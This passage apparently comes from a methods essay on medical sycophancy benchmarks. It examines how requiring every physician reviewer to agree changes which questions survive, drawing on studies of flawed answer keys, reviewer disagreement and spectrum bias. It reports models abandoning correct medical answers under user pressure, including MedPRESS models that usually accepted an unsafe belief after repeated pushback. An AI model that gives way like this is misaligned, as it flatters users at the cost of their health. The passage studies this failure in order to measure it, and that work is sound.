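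The same physicians passed 73% of items from MedBench, 78% from MedJourney and 86% from LLMEval-Med itself. The ranking deserves some caution because Zhang and colleagues were comparing their own questions with those of other teams, but one in seven of their own items still failed. They then built subsets containing only the items that every physician had validated. This is a unanimity filter, but they used it to compare models' medical performance, not their sycophancy.

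A more recent audit suggests that plainly wrong keys are a minority of the defects. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, had language models check 612 questions from four medical question sets, including MedQA. Most were hard questions on which leading models disagreed or all twelve models compared were wrong. After a second review, 125 complaints remained. The key was wrong in 22 cases and outdated in three, while 37 questions had another defensible answer and 63 were ambiguous. Removing the flagged questions raised the models' accuracy by two to three points.

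No physician has confirmed the problems the auditor reported, and Nananukul and Kejriwal released the flagged questions so that clinicians could check them. Of the 22 answer keys the auditor judged wrong, 18 belonged to the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed. The auditor may have been right about these, or it may have made the same mistakes as the models. It flagged none of the 60 questions that all twelve models had answered correctly, but if it shared the models' errors, it would have missed any wrong keys there too.

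Answer keys that language models helped to write can be much worse than exam keys. For MedCalc-Bench, GPT-4 extracted the facts from each patient's notes and scripts calculated the score. Ye and colleagues had five copies of a newer model recalculate each answer without seeing the original, and accepted a new answer when at least four copies agreed, or when three agreed and another came close. They estimate that at least 27% of the 1,047 original keys were wrong or belonged to questions that nobody could answer from the notes. In one case, the original pipeline had apparently mistaken haemoglobin for albumin. In another, the question required a correction meant for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

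Physicians then recalculated the 50 cases in which the old and new answers differed most, with one physician on each case. The new key matched the physician's answer in 37 of these especially difficult cases, compared with 10 for the original key. In the 13 cases where the new answer differed from the physician's, the copies had still largely agreed with one another. Ye and colleagues warn that copies of one model may consistently misread a scoring rule in the same way, which a vote among them would not catch. Four leading models scored 16 to 23 points higher in accuracy against the corrected keys than against the original ones.

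*ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of how well models answer questions from hospital records, had similar trouble. One emergency physician audited 120 questions, most of them twice with different model answers, for a total of 241 reviews. The physician rated 44% of the reference answers as fully correct, 29.5% as wrong and 19.5% as in need of revision. Of the good answers that the automatic grader had marked as failures, 63% had failed because of a faulty reference answer. A single reviewer can be mistaken too, but one physician's habits alone are unlikely to explain an error rate this high.

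The benefit of a unanimity filter therefore depends heavily on where the keys came from. If a model again gives way on 10% of correctly keyed items and 60% of wrongly keyed ones, a key error rate of 2.9%, as in the MedQA review, raises its sycophancy score from 10% to about 11.5%. Three independent reviewers could remove nearly all of that excess, but it is only 1.5 points. With a key error rate of 27%, as in MedCalc-Bench, the score would be 23.5%, and the same three reviewers would bring it down to about 10.6%.

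A test builder could fix many of these errors by correcting the answer key instead of dropping the question. For example, a physician who notices that a script has counted a value twice can usually supply the right total. Ye and colleagues replaced wrong answers in the key with recalculated ones. Where nobody could calculate the score, they suggested keeping the question and making "not available" the right answer. Correcting the key avoids shrinking the test, but it works only when the physicians can agree on the right answer.

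## Which questions a unanimity rule removes and how the score changes

The unanimity filter removes questions on which physicians can't agree, along with some that one reviewer misread. An invented pool of questions illustrates how these removals change the mix.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the candidate pool has 1,000 items. Of these, 600 are textbook questions, like the one about antibiotics for a cold, and each reviewer endorses the answer key with probability 0.98. Another 250 require some clinical judgement, and the probability is 0.85. The last 150 are questions on which practice is divided, like the one about the small aneurysm, and the probability is 0.60. If three reviewers decide independently, the probability that all three endorse the key for a disputed-practice item, and so keep it in the test, is 0.60³, or about 0.22.

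| Invented group | Chance that one reviewer endorses the key | Candidate pool | Left after three reviewers | Left after five reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.98 | 600 (60%) | 565 (75.2%) | 542 (81.6%) |
| Judgement | 0.85 | 250 (25%) | 154 (20.5%) | 111 (16.7%) |
| Disputed practice | 0.60 | 150 (15%) | 32 (4.3%) | 12 (1.8%) |
| All items | | 1,000 | 751 | 665 |

Adding reviewers narrows the test because each one keeps 98% of the remaining textbook items but only 60% of the remaining disputed-practice items. Going from three reviewers to five removes 20 of the 32 remaining disputed-practice items, and it barely improves the answer key if physicians share half their mistakes, as in the earlier example.

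Real groups would be less uniform than these. Suppose half the disputed-practice items had an endorsement probability of 0.90 and half 0.30. The average would still be 0.60, but three reviewers would keep about 57 items, and 55 of them would come from the half that few physicians dispute. Counting the surviving items by topic would therefore overestimate how much disagreement was left in the test.

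The filter can also keep a disputed question with the less popular answer as its key. Suppose each disputed-practice question has two options, 60% of physicians favour one of them, and three physicians answer without seeing a key. All three would choose the less popular option on 0.40³ of the questions, or about 10 of the 150. They would all choose the more popular option on another 32, so nearly a quarter of the roughly 42 surviving disputed-practice questions would have a key that most physicians reject.

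### From the mix of questions to the score

Suppose a model gives way on 10% of the textbook items, 20% of the judgement items and 40% of the disputed-practice items (these rates are also invented). Its deference rate is 17% on the whole pool, 13.3% on the items that three reviewers retain and 12.2% on those that five retain. The rate falls only because the mix of questions changes, since the model behaves the same way throughout.

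A second model might show the reverse pattern, deferring on 20% of the textbook items, 15% of the judgement items and 10% of the disputed-practice items. This could happen if it politely gave way on settled facts but, on open questions, kept repeating that the choice depends on the patient. Its deference rate would rise from 17.25% on the whole pool to about 18.5% when three reviewers must agree and 19.0% when five must.

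Both results follow from one equation:

retained rate − pool rate = share removed × (retained rate − removed rate)

For the first model, requiring three reviewers to agree removes 24.9% of the items. The model gives way on 28.0% of the removed items and 13.3% of the retained ones, so its score falls by about 3.7 percentage points. The second model gives way less often on the removed items than on the retained ones, so its score rises by 1.3 points. The physicians' votes determine the share of items removed, but the direction of the bias depends on whether the model gives way more often on those items, which has to be measured separately.

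The equation also limits how large the bias can be. In the radiology test by Geduk and colleagues, a filter would have removed seven of 200 cases, so it could have changed the deference rate by at most 3.5 percentage points, even if a model deferred on all seven and on no others. For the 40 shoulder patients, requiring all six physicians to choose the same plan would have removed 34, and the score on the remaining six could differ greatly from the score on all 40.

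The two invented models are almost tied on the full pool, at 17% and 17.25%. After three reviewers filter the questions, the models are five points apart and the first looks clearly better, although it is four times as likely as the second to give way on disputed practice. That ranking would mislead someone choosing a model to answer patients' questions about unsettled treatments.

A lower score after filtering is also ambiguous. Three independent reviewers lowered the measured rate by 2.4 points in the example of wrong answer keys by removing faulty items, and they lower it by 3.7 points here by removing disputed ones. A builder who sees only the total score can't tell these effects apart. Also reporting the deference rate on the removed items would help distinguish them.

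### How many items another reviewer costs

A test builder who has tried two reviewers can estimate how many more items a third would remove. For questions with a yes or no answer, the share of items that split three reviewers is exactly 1.5 times the share that split two, provided any two reviewers are as likely to disagree as any other two.

With three reviewers and two possible answers, the share of items that split the reviewers is 1.5 times the average disagreement rate for pairs. When the reviewers split, two give one answer and the third gives the other, so two of the three pairs disagree. When all three give the same answer, no pair disagrees. The average disagreement rate for pairs is therefore two-thirds of the share of items that split all three. The same result comes from probabilities. If each reviewer independently says yes to an item with probability q, two reviewers split with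 probability 2q(1 − q), and three split with probability 1 − q³ − (1 − q)³ = 3q(1 − q).

If two physicians disagree on 22.5% of yes/no judgements, the rate reported for HealthBench, three would split on about 34%, which is 1.5 times as many. With more than two possible answers, that ratio is at most 1.5, because an item with three different answers has three disagreeing pairs instead of two, but the rule still removes only one item. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) describes reviewers who checked labels for chest X-ray reports. They were unanimous on 77% of the labels, split two to one on 21%, and gave three different answers on 2%. Pairs of reviewers must have disagreed on 16% of the labels on average, and a unanimity rule would remove 23%, which is 1.44 times as many.

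With more than three reviewers, the number of items they split on is not a fixed multiple of the number for two. Five reviewers answering yes or no split on between 1.9 and 2.5 times as many items as two do. The ratio is closer to 1.9 when disagreement is concentrated in a few very divisive items and closer to 2.5 when it is spread thinly over many.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 chest X-rays on which five radiologists independently marked each of several findings as present or absent. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, all five radiologists agreed on 345 X-rays, while they split four to one on 105 and three to two on 50. These counts can be used to calculate how many X-rays a unanimity rule would remove, on average, if a smaller panel were drawn at random from the same five radiologists.

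| Finding | Removed by two radiologists | Removed by three | Removed by all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 14.4% | 21.6% | 31.0% |
| Lung opacity (an abnormally white area) | 22.7% | 34.1% | 46.2% |
| Enlarged heart | 32.7% | 49.1% | 67.6% |

The choice of finding matters about as much as the size of the panel. Requiring unanimity would remove slightly more of the X-rays when two radiologists judge whether the heart is enlarged than when five judge whether support devices are present. All five read the same images, so image quality and patient mix can't explain the difference.

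Specialists can disagree even when a question has only two possible diagnoses. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin disease under the microscope, independently examined slides from 73 cases to tell a skin cancer from a wart. All six agreed on 43 cases (58.9%), and they split three to three on five. A unanimity filter would have discarded the 30 cases on which they disagreed, even though their pooled votes scored 0.97 for separating the two diagnoses, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

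### Who sits on the panel

Two panels of the same size can keep different questions. For *Artificial Intelligence-Based Application Provides Accurate Medical Triage Advice* (2021), Delshad, Dontaraju and Chengat wrote 50 short patient descriptions and asked clinicians whether each patient should go to an emergency room, go to urgent care within a day, see a primary care physician within three days or stay at home. An emergency physician and a physician assistant agreed on 28 of the 50.

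The app under test, which made the same four-way choice, agreed with both clinicians on 24 cases. Delshad and colleagues gave the other 26 to six emergency physicians at a different health system, who were unanimous on nine. On four of the 26, the first two clinicians had agreed with each other but not with the app. Even if all four were among the nine, at least five of the nine had split the original pair. A unanimity rule would have removed those cases if applied to the first panel but kept them if applied to the second, although the second panel was three times as large.

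The invented pool can produce such a reversal only by chance, because every reviewer in it is equally likely to endorse a key. That was not true of the reviewers in the triage study. Delshad and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between the first two clinicians to the physician assistant, who considered the possible diagnoses less rigorously. In a later group of hospital internists, most of the variation came from a few physicians who were more cautious than their colleagues. If one such physician joins a panel, the filter may remove many questions that the other members consider settled.

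The two groups also differed after discussion. The internists discussed all 50 cases and agreed on an answer for each. Eight of their answers differed from a combined key, which used the emergency physicians' consensus for the 26 difficult cases and the first phase's unanimous answers for the rest. One of the eight cases was a 45-year-old heavy smoker with leg pain. The emergency physicians sent him to the emergency room, probably because he could lose the leg if an artery was blocked, while the internists thought he could see a primary care physician. A sycophancy test based on either key would penalize a model for switching to the other group's answer.

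### Which answers disappear

The filter may also remove one kind of answer far more often than another. By majority vote, the five radiologists found an enlarged heart on 151 of the 500 X-rays. They were unanimous on 162, but found an enlarged heart on only six of those. The filter would keep 45% of the X-rays on which the majority considered the heart normal and 4% of those on which the majority considered it enlarged.

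In a sycophancy test built from the unanimous X-rays, the user would insist in nearly every item that a normal heart is enlarged. The test could hardly measure whether a model would abandon a correct finding of disease because the user felt well, which is probably the more dangerous mistake. The test's builder could detect this loss by comparing how often each answer appears in the key before and after filtering.

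The triage study suggests a similar loss. Emergency clinicians generally agreed about patients who needed emergency care and disagreed more about those better suited to urgent or outpatient care. A unanimity filter would therefore tend to keep the emergencies and drop the patients for whom waiting a day or two might be reasonable. A user who would rather stay at home has the most room to argue in those dropped cases.

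For *HateCheck* (2020), a test for systems that detect hate speech, five people labelled each of 3,901 short texts. On 22 texts, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. Many texts came from templates in which only the targeted group changed, so dropping the 22 alone would have left hatred of some groups less well represented than hatred of others. *HateCheck* therefore dropped every text made from the same templates as those 22, 173 texts in all. A medical test that repeats one scenario with patients of different ages or sexes could follow the same rule, but it would lose more questions.

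Selection rules based on physicians' labels don't always favour easy cases. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) began with 716 cases that three dermatologists had reviewed, and kept the 318 whose photographs all three considered good enough to judge. The researchers then kept only the 78 cases in which they could divide the published diagnoses into three valid sets, one for each dermatologist. These 78 had more diagnoses per case than the 240 excluded, and the dermatologists were less confident about them. The result shows that test builders should compare the retained and removed items before assuming that a rule has made the test easier or harder. It doesn't contradict the claim that unanimity favours easy items, because the second rule didn't require the dermatologists to agree on a diagnosis.

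### What happens when borderline cases are left out

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem since 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out that a diagnostic test can look better in a study than in practice if the study includes too narrow a range of patients. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) use a pregnancy test to explain this in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Nearly everyone at an antenatal clinic is either clearly pregnant or a companion who clearly isn't, so the test will seem more accurate there than in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy.

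The usual measures of a test's accuracy are sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the test detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a disease defined by a threshold, as diabetes is by blood sugar, and assumed that 20% of people had it. Sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% when many people were close to the threshold, compared with 98% and 99% when few were.

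Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, did the same with real blood samples. They compared commercial and in-house antibody tests with a laboratory measure of how well each of 856 samples neutralized the virus, counting a value of 20 or more as positive. Then they removed the 241 samples with values between 1 and 100 and recalculated the results. They fixed this range in advance and tried no other, so they did not choose it to get a striking result.

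Leaving out the borderline samples made every test look better, mostly by raising its sensitivity. The weakest of the four main tests gained nearly ten percentage points, from 85.3%, while the most sensitive gained about two, from 97.2%. Another test gained about seven points and reached 100%, apparently overtaking the one that had been best on the full sample. The gap between the strongest and weakest tests narrowed, and the new figures closely resembled those the manufacturers had published.

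Discarding unclear results has a similar effect. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe a pooled analysis of heart scans, some of which were partly unreadable. On an accuracy scale where 1 is perfect, the scan scored 0.93 when unreadable results were counted against it and 0.96 to 0.99 when they were treated more leniently, including by leaving them out. Pavlou and colleagues recommend reporting unclear results separately from positive and negative ones.

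The size of the effect varies widely between studies. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of 184 studies, which found that designs that sampled patients and healthy people separately overestimated performance about threefold. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, which covered 487 studies, put the ratio at 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy people. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so that estimate alone doesn't establish whether such comparisons raise or lower measured performance.

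The comparison with sycophancy tests is limited. An antibody test measures the amount of antibody, so it is likely to fail on samples with few antibodies, and samples that are borderline for the reference method are usually borderline for the test too. Disagreement among physicians is not directly connected in this way to how readily a model defers. The antibody results show that removing borderline cases can change a score and a ranking by a practically important amount, but not that removing disputed questions will lower a deference rate.

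### Medical AI and uncertain labels

Studies of medical AI are more relevant because they examine the same kind of answer key. Dermatologists who diagnose from photographs often list several possible conditions in order of likelihood, and earlier evaluations merged their lists into a single top diagnosis. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) used the same lists to generate 1,000 plausible answer keys and scored four image classifiers against all of them.

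For at least a quarter of the photographs, the top diagnosis was significantly uncertain. A classifier's accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points depending on the answer key, and scoring against the single merged key typically overestimated it. The exact figures depend on how much one trusts the dermatologists. Stutz and colleagues could not determine the right level of trust, so they varied it.

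Six dermatologists looked at one of the study's photographs of a spot on the skin. Their likeliest diagnoses were melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and a harmless growth of blood vessels. One classifier offered three diagnoses that did not include melanoma, and its list contained the top diagnosis in 70% of the generated answer keys. Another classifier included melanoma and was right under every key. A unanimity filter would drop this photograph, so the score would no longer reflect this difference between the two classifiers.

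On other questions, filtering does help tell good models from bad ones. Elangovan and colleagues compare an expert's answer on a divided question to the toss of a biased coin. If 60% of experts favour the majority answer, another expert will match it about 60% of the time and has almost no chance of matching it on 80 out of 100 such questions. Someone guessing at random would match it on half, so a test of such questions can barely separate an expert from a guesser.

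Their results with real models agree with this. The older Gemini 2.5 appeared to do better than Gemini 3.0 on X-rays that had split the radiologists three to two, but Gemini 3.0 did better on the unanimous ones. This is good evidence for using unanimous items to compare models' accuracy. It applies less directly to the deference rate, which needs no answer key.

Removing unclear questions may also change the score very little. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* reports that dropping exam questions that were ambiguous or missing information made no significant difference to accuracy. But most exam questions are written to have one best answer, and the physicians unanimously judged very few of them ambiguous, so removing those few could not have changed the score much.

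### Easy for physicians and easy for models

The filter selects questions that physicians find easy to agree on. The evidence is mixed on whether these questions are also easy for models.

In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, researchers collected magnified skin images that AI models consistently misclassified and showed them to dermatologists. The dermatologists' agreement with the reference diagnosis had a kappa of 0.08 on these images, compared with 0.61 on a control set. They also agreed less with one another, with a kappa of 0.275 compared with 0.456. Outside medicine, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) also reports lower agreement among human annotators on the examples that remained after researchers removed those that were easy for a language model. Agreement was lower still when the model was stronger.

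In the chest X-ray data, this overlap depends on the task. For lung opacity, Gemini 3.0 matched the majority on 81% of all X-rays and 89% of the unanimous ones, so the filter would have raised its score. For support devices, such as tubes, three additional radiologists matched the majority on 93% of all X-rays and 98% of the unanimous ones, but Gemini 3.0 and GPT-5.1 both stayed at 72%. Both models did slightly better when one of the five radiologists had dissented than when all five agreed.

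A model may answer a question correctly at first and still have trouble defending its answer. In *MedPRESS*, the models rarely agreed with the unsafe belief at first but usually did after four rounds of pressure, even though a panel of physicians would probably have approved nearly all of those items unanimously.

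## Why physicians disagree about a test question

Physicians can disagree about a test question because medicine has no settled answer, because the question leaves out a fact, because one of them works in a different specialty, or because one of them would have answered differently on another day. The unanimity filter removes the question in every case, even though a test builder could often repair it. One objection to the filter is that it removes the clinically uncertain questions, which would be true if physicians disagreed mainly for the first reason.

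Rewriting a question can resolve a disagreement between physicians only if the uncertainty behind it is reducible, meaning that more information or clearer wording would remove it. Uncertainty is irreducible when it remains because medical knowledge does not settle the question. If the aneurysm item doesn't give the size of the aneurysm, specialists may disagree because they imagine different sizes, and adding the size could resolve the disagreement. If they know the size and still disagree because nobody has good evidence that treatment is safer than waiting, rewriting the item won't help.

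### Missing facts and unclear labels

*OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tests how well AI systems check drug recommendations for lung cancer. Two oncologists separately labelled 50 of its cases as supported by the evidence, partially supported, unsupported, or lacking the information needed to judge. They disagreed on 16. Both wrote down their reasoning for every case, so the researchers could look for why they disagreed.

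In seven of the 16 disagreements, the case left out information about the patient. One oncologist applied the test's definitions strictly and wanted to know about earlier treatments and performance status, a rating of how well a patient manages daily life. The other thought the genetic evidence about the tumour was enough. Three more concerned crizotinib, a drug for tumours with a particular genetic change. The label depended on whether "supported" meant that regulators had approved the drug or that it was the best one available. Two concerned patients in poor general condition, and the other four followed no common pattern.

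Only the three crizotinib cases look like disputes about treatment, and a clearer definition of "supported" might have resolved even those. The researchers deliberately included many difficult cases, so the 32% split rate is probably higher than it would be for the whole test.

A unanimity filter would have removed nine of the ten cases labelled as lacking information, but only one of the 20 unsupported recommendations. Unsupported recommendations would then have made up 56% of the cases, up from 40%. Adding the missing facts might make the oncologists agree, but it would defeat the purpose of those cases, which is to test whether a system notices that information is missing. It would be better to tell reviewers exactly which facts they need before they can judge a drug.

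The rating form can also cause disagreement. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), radiologists reviewed X-ray labels suggested by language models and chose "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree". They didn't distinguish consistently between the last two, so the researchers merged them. Before they did, a filter requiring unanimity could have removed an X-ray because two radiologists noticed the same mistake but rated it differently.

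### Questions that medicine has not settled

Unruptured brain aneurysms are an example of irreducible uncertainty. According to *Factors Influencing the Management of Unruptured Intracranial Aneurysms*, about 3% of people have one, and 30 to 40% of patients die if a rupture causes bleeding around the brain. A large study published in 2003 found that aneurysms under 7 millimetres very rarely burst, but its investigators did not randomly assign patients to treatment or observation. If surgeons had treated the aneurysms that looked most dangerous, the ones left under observation would have been safer than average, and the study would have underestimated the risk.

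Specialists have little firm evidence to guide them. *Survey of European neurosurgeons' management of unruptured intracranial aneurysms* (Skodvin, Kloster and colleagues, 2020) covers 420 neurosurgeons and describes inconsistent practice and a lack of high-grade guidelines.

Tools meant to guide the decision have not settled it either. Kailaya-Vasan, Frantzias and colleagues (2021), in *Current decision support tools fail to agree or predict therapeutic decisions*, applied two of them to 366 patients at a British hospital. One tool scores patients using expert consensus, and the other estimates the risk of rupture. The tools agreed poorly with each other and with the hospital team's decisions. Fonseca, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Unruptured Intracranial Aneurysm Treatment Score Concordance for Unruptured Aneurysm Treatment*, compared another hospital's decisions with the consensus score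 and found a match in 69.3% of cases, with a kappa of only 0.25. Treatment decisions also reflect patients' wishes and surgeons' skills, so not all of this mismatch is disagreement about the evidence.

Specialists may disagree about a test question on an aneurysm even when it states the patient's age and the aneurysm's size and position. Better wording can't settle the question, though new trials could.

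### A reviewer outside their specialty

Won, Kook and Jo (2026), in *Think Like a Doctor*, had three physicians compare two versions of a simulated patient. In each of 41 conversations, the physicians chose the reply that sounded more like a real patient or called the two comparable. One of them, a gastroenterologist, chose "comparable" in 22 conversations, mostly in cases unrelated to the digestive system.

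Won and colleagues measured agreement with AC1, which corrects for chance as kappa does but is less distorted when most ratings fall into one category. AC1 was 0.06 across all 41 pairs and 0.48 across the 19 where the gastroenterologist stated a preference. The gastroenterologist rated the other 22 pairs "comparable", but the reported percentages imply that one colleague chose that answer for only one of them and the other colleague for none. The gastroenterologist seems to have used it partly to abstain.

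A unanimity filter would have counted it as a dissenting vote. The filter would have removed all 22 pairs and left at most eight of the 41. Without the gastroenterologist on the panel, 17 would have remained.

But this one reviewer does not explain all the disagreement. The other two physicians agreed on 41.5% of all the pairs and on 42.1% of the 19 left after the unfamiliar cases were set aside, so their agreement barely changed. The rise in AC1 is also partly automatic, because it comes from dropping the pairs on which one physician gave an answer the others almost never gave. And the physicians were judging whether a patient sounded real, which is more subjective than judging whether a drug is safe.

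### A reviewer who changes their mind

Physicians also disagree with themselves. Jackson, Frederick and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, studied pathologists who read a set of 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* gives that study's results by diagnosis. Pathologists repeated their earlier diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of cancers still confined to the milk ducts, and only 53% of cases of atypia, in which the cells look abnormal but are not cancer.

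Even small inconsistencies in each physician's answers can make a panel disagree often. Suppose three physicians hold the same considered view on a yes/no question, but each independently answers against it 10% of the time. All three will give the same answer only 73% of the time, so the filter would remove about a quarter of the questions on which they share a view. A test builder could measure this inconsistency by giving each physician some of the same items again a few months later.

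The four causes overlap. The pathologists were least consistent on atypia, which lies between healthy tissue and cancer, so a pathologist may waver because the biopsy itself is hard to classify.

### What splits the physicians in HealthBench

The best evidence on which causes matter most comes from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that physicians graded against written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a model's reply met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, each of which combined a conversation, a reply and one criterion.

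In a separate process, physicians had also agreed on the kind of uncertainty present in 711 of the conversations, which account for 8,526 cases. Uncertainty was reducible if it came from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, and irreducible if it came from genuine medical ambiguity.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (reference) |
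| Only irreducible | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a split are the number of split cases divided by the number of unanimous ones, and the odds ratio compares these odds with those for cases without uncertainty. Reducible uncertainty more than doubled the odds of a split, while irreducible uncertainty alone made almost no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of irreducible uncertainty runs from 0.82 to 1.25, which corresponds to a split rate between about 11% and 16%. Irreducible uncertainty could therefore have a modest effect in either direction, but not one as large as that of reducible uncertainty.

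Among 3,230 cases tagged for context, physicians also disagreed more often when the conversation gave too little context (35.3%) than when it gave enough (25.8%).

These results count against the claim that the filter mainly removes unsettled questions. It would remove about 1,640 of the 8,526 cases. About 59% of those would involve reducible uncertainty, and only 19% irreducible uncertainty alone. Cases with only irreducible uncertainty would rise from 27.9% of the full pool to 29.9% of the retained set. The share of questions about disputed practice fell in the invented pool only because that example assumed reviewers would disagree most about them.

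If HealthBench is typical, requiring every physician to agree mostly removes badly specified questions, which a test builder could fix, and keeps medically unsettled questions when the physicians all agree that they are unsettled.

### How far the HealthBench result reaches

The physicians in HealthBench graded replies rather than choosing treatments, so two specialists who would make opposite choices about the aneurysm could both approve a reply that calls both options reasonable.

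This probably describes many of the tagged cases. The average split rate across the three groups in the table is 19.2%. Borgohain and Mariathas report the same rate for HealthBench's "hedging" cases, the lowest of seven groups. If these are the same cases, as seems likely, the physicians were mostly judging how well the reply dealt with uncertainty. A sycophancy test that requires a choice between scans and treatment could divide physicians much more.

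The tags also cover only conversations on which physicians agreed about the uncertainty. Suppose three specialists are sure that the aneurysm should be left alone and two are sure that it should be treated. They would not agree that medical knowledge leaves the question open, so the conversation might never receive the "irreducible" tag. The result is therefore weak evidence about controversies in which both sides feel certain.

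Only two physicians graded the reply in 94.1% of cases. A larger panel would find more disagreements, but not necessarily in a different kind of case.

The uncertainty tags also predict individual splits poorly, explaining about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Physicians agreed on 72% of the cases with reducible uncertainty and split on 13.2% of those with none. So most splits must depend on something besides the tag, such as how a particular reply fits a particular criterion.

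Borgohain and Mariathas looked for other explanations for the disagreement and found little support for them. The criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the split rate by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians showed no sign of disagreeing less within their own specialty, but this was a weak test because each physician's specialty had to be inferred from the cases they graded. Simple features of the text, such as its length, predicted splits only slightly better than chance, and a computer representation of its meaning did no better than chance. Test builders probably need to ask the panel to find out which items will split it.

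The "case-level residual" is the 81.8% of variation in the physicians' yes/no marks that remains after accounting for differences between physicians (2.4%) and between criteria (15.8%). It includes disagreement, but also real differences between replies, since one reply may clearly meet a criterion that another clearly fails.

The reported numbers allow a rough estimate of how much of the variance in marks comes from physicians disagreeing about the same case. Two physicians split on 22% of cases, so the average variance within a case is half of that, or 0.11. This is about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. After subtracting the 2.4% for consistently strict or lenient physicians, about 58 of the 81.8 points are disagreement and about 23 are differences between replies. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the 58 points comes from physicians being inconsistent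 with themselves.

Borgohain and Mariathas also did not test whether adding the missing context reduces disagreement among physicians. Conversations with missing context may differ from the rest in other ways, and some of these differences could cause the extra disagreement. A direct test would take conversations with missing context, add the missing facts to a random half, and have physicians grade both groups.

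### When physicians have to choose an answer

Physicians can also disagree widely about clinical judgements themselves, even when the medicine is settled. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) compared how eight physicians and a committee of three senior cardiologists sorted 30 invented patients into three categories of risk for heart disease and stroke. Each physician's agreement with the committee, measured by a kappa that penalises larger mistakes more heavily, ranged from 0.15 for one physician to 0.93 for another.

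Yet a European guideline largely determines the right risk category. For most patients, a formula calculates ten-year risk from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol, and age-specific thresholds determine which category that risk falls into. Patients with certain conditions, such as diabetes, follow separate rules. The three senior cardiologists initially disagreed on only three of the 30 patients.

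Unclear wording is unlikely to explain most of the spread, because three cardiologists had approved every description for clarity and completeness. Two descriptions still left unclear whether the patient smoked. More likely, some of the eight physicians didn't apply the formula accurately. Ferreira Santos and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than half of clinicians regularly used a risk calculator. Requiring all eight physicians to agree could remove many patients whose category a calculator would settle, while requiring the three senior cardiologists to agree would remove three patients.

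In medical ethics, no formula can decide between a patient's privacy and safety. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues, 2024), 12 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about ethical problems and agreed with one another only 55.9% of the time. On a question about confidentiality for teenagers seeking sexual health advice, some would make exceptions if someone might be at risk, while others would keep the secret.

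Soffer and colleagues suggest that some of this disagreement may reflect value pluralism, the view that conflicting values can be equally valid. If so, more facts would not always produce agreement. But they also found that some disagreements arose because an answer overlooked details of the situation. They had also told the language models that wrote the questions to make them ambiguous, so the 55.9% figure is a poor guide to how often physicians disagree about ordinary ethical questions.

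The best evidence that physicians disagree more about uncertain items comes from breast pathology. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists matched the reference diagnosis for 75.3% of biopsies overall but only 48% of those with atypia, the category between healthy tissue and cancer. *Factors associated with interobserver variation amongst pathologists*, a review of studies on the lining of the womb, also found the poorest agreement on atypical samples. Keeping only the questions on which every physician agrees would remove these borderline biopsies far more often than clear cancers.

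Shared criteria and training may reduce some of this uncertainty. *Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia at the Margin of Lumpectomy* compares three studies of borderline breast tissue. The pathologists were unanimous on none of the slides in one study, 32% in another, and 58% in the third, where they had first received shared criteria and training. The studies used different slides and pathologists, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

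The pathology results and the HealthBench results are compatible because the reviewers had different tasks. A pathologist has to assign even a borderline biopsy to one category, while a physician grading a reply can approve of one that admits the uncertainty. The filter is therefore more likely to remove uncertain items when physicians have to choose between options than when they judge whether a reply handled the choice well.

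### Agreeing that a question is open

A panel can be unanimous in two ways: every physician would choose the same option, or every physician, asked separately, judges that the question is open, meaning that medical knowledge does not settle which option is best. Physicians who agree that a question is open may still choose different options.

For the aneurysm, a test builder could ask each specialist two questions: "Which would you recommend?" and "Would a colleague who recommended the other option be making a medical mistake?" Five specialists might respond in any of these ways:

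| What they recommend | What they think of the other option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All five recommend scans | All five call treatment a mistake | Unanimous on one answer |
| All five recommend scans | All five call treatment reasonable | Unanimous on one answer and that the question is open |
| Three recommend scans, two treatment | All five call the other option reasonable | Unanimous only that the question is open |
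| Three recommend scans, two treatment | Each side calls the other's choice a mistake | Unanimous on neither |

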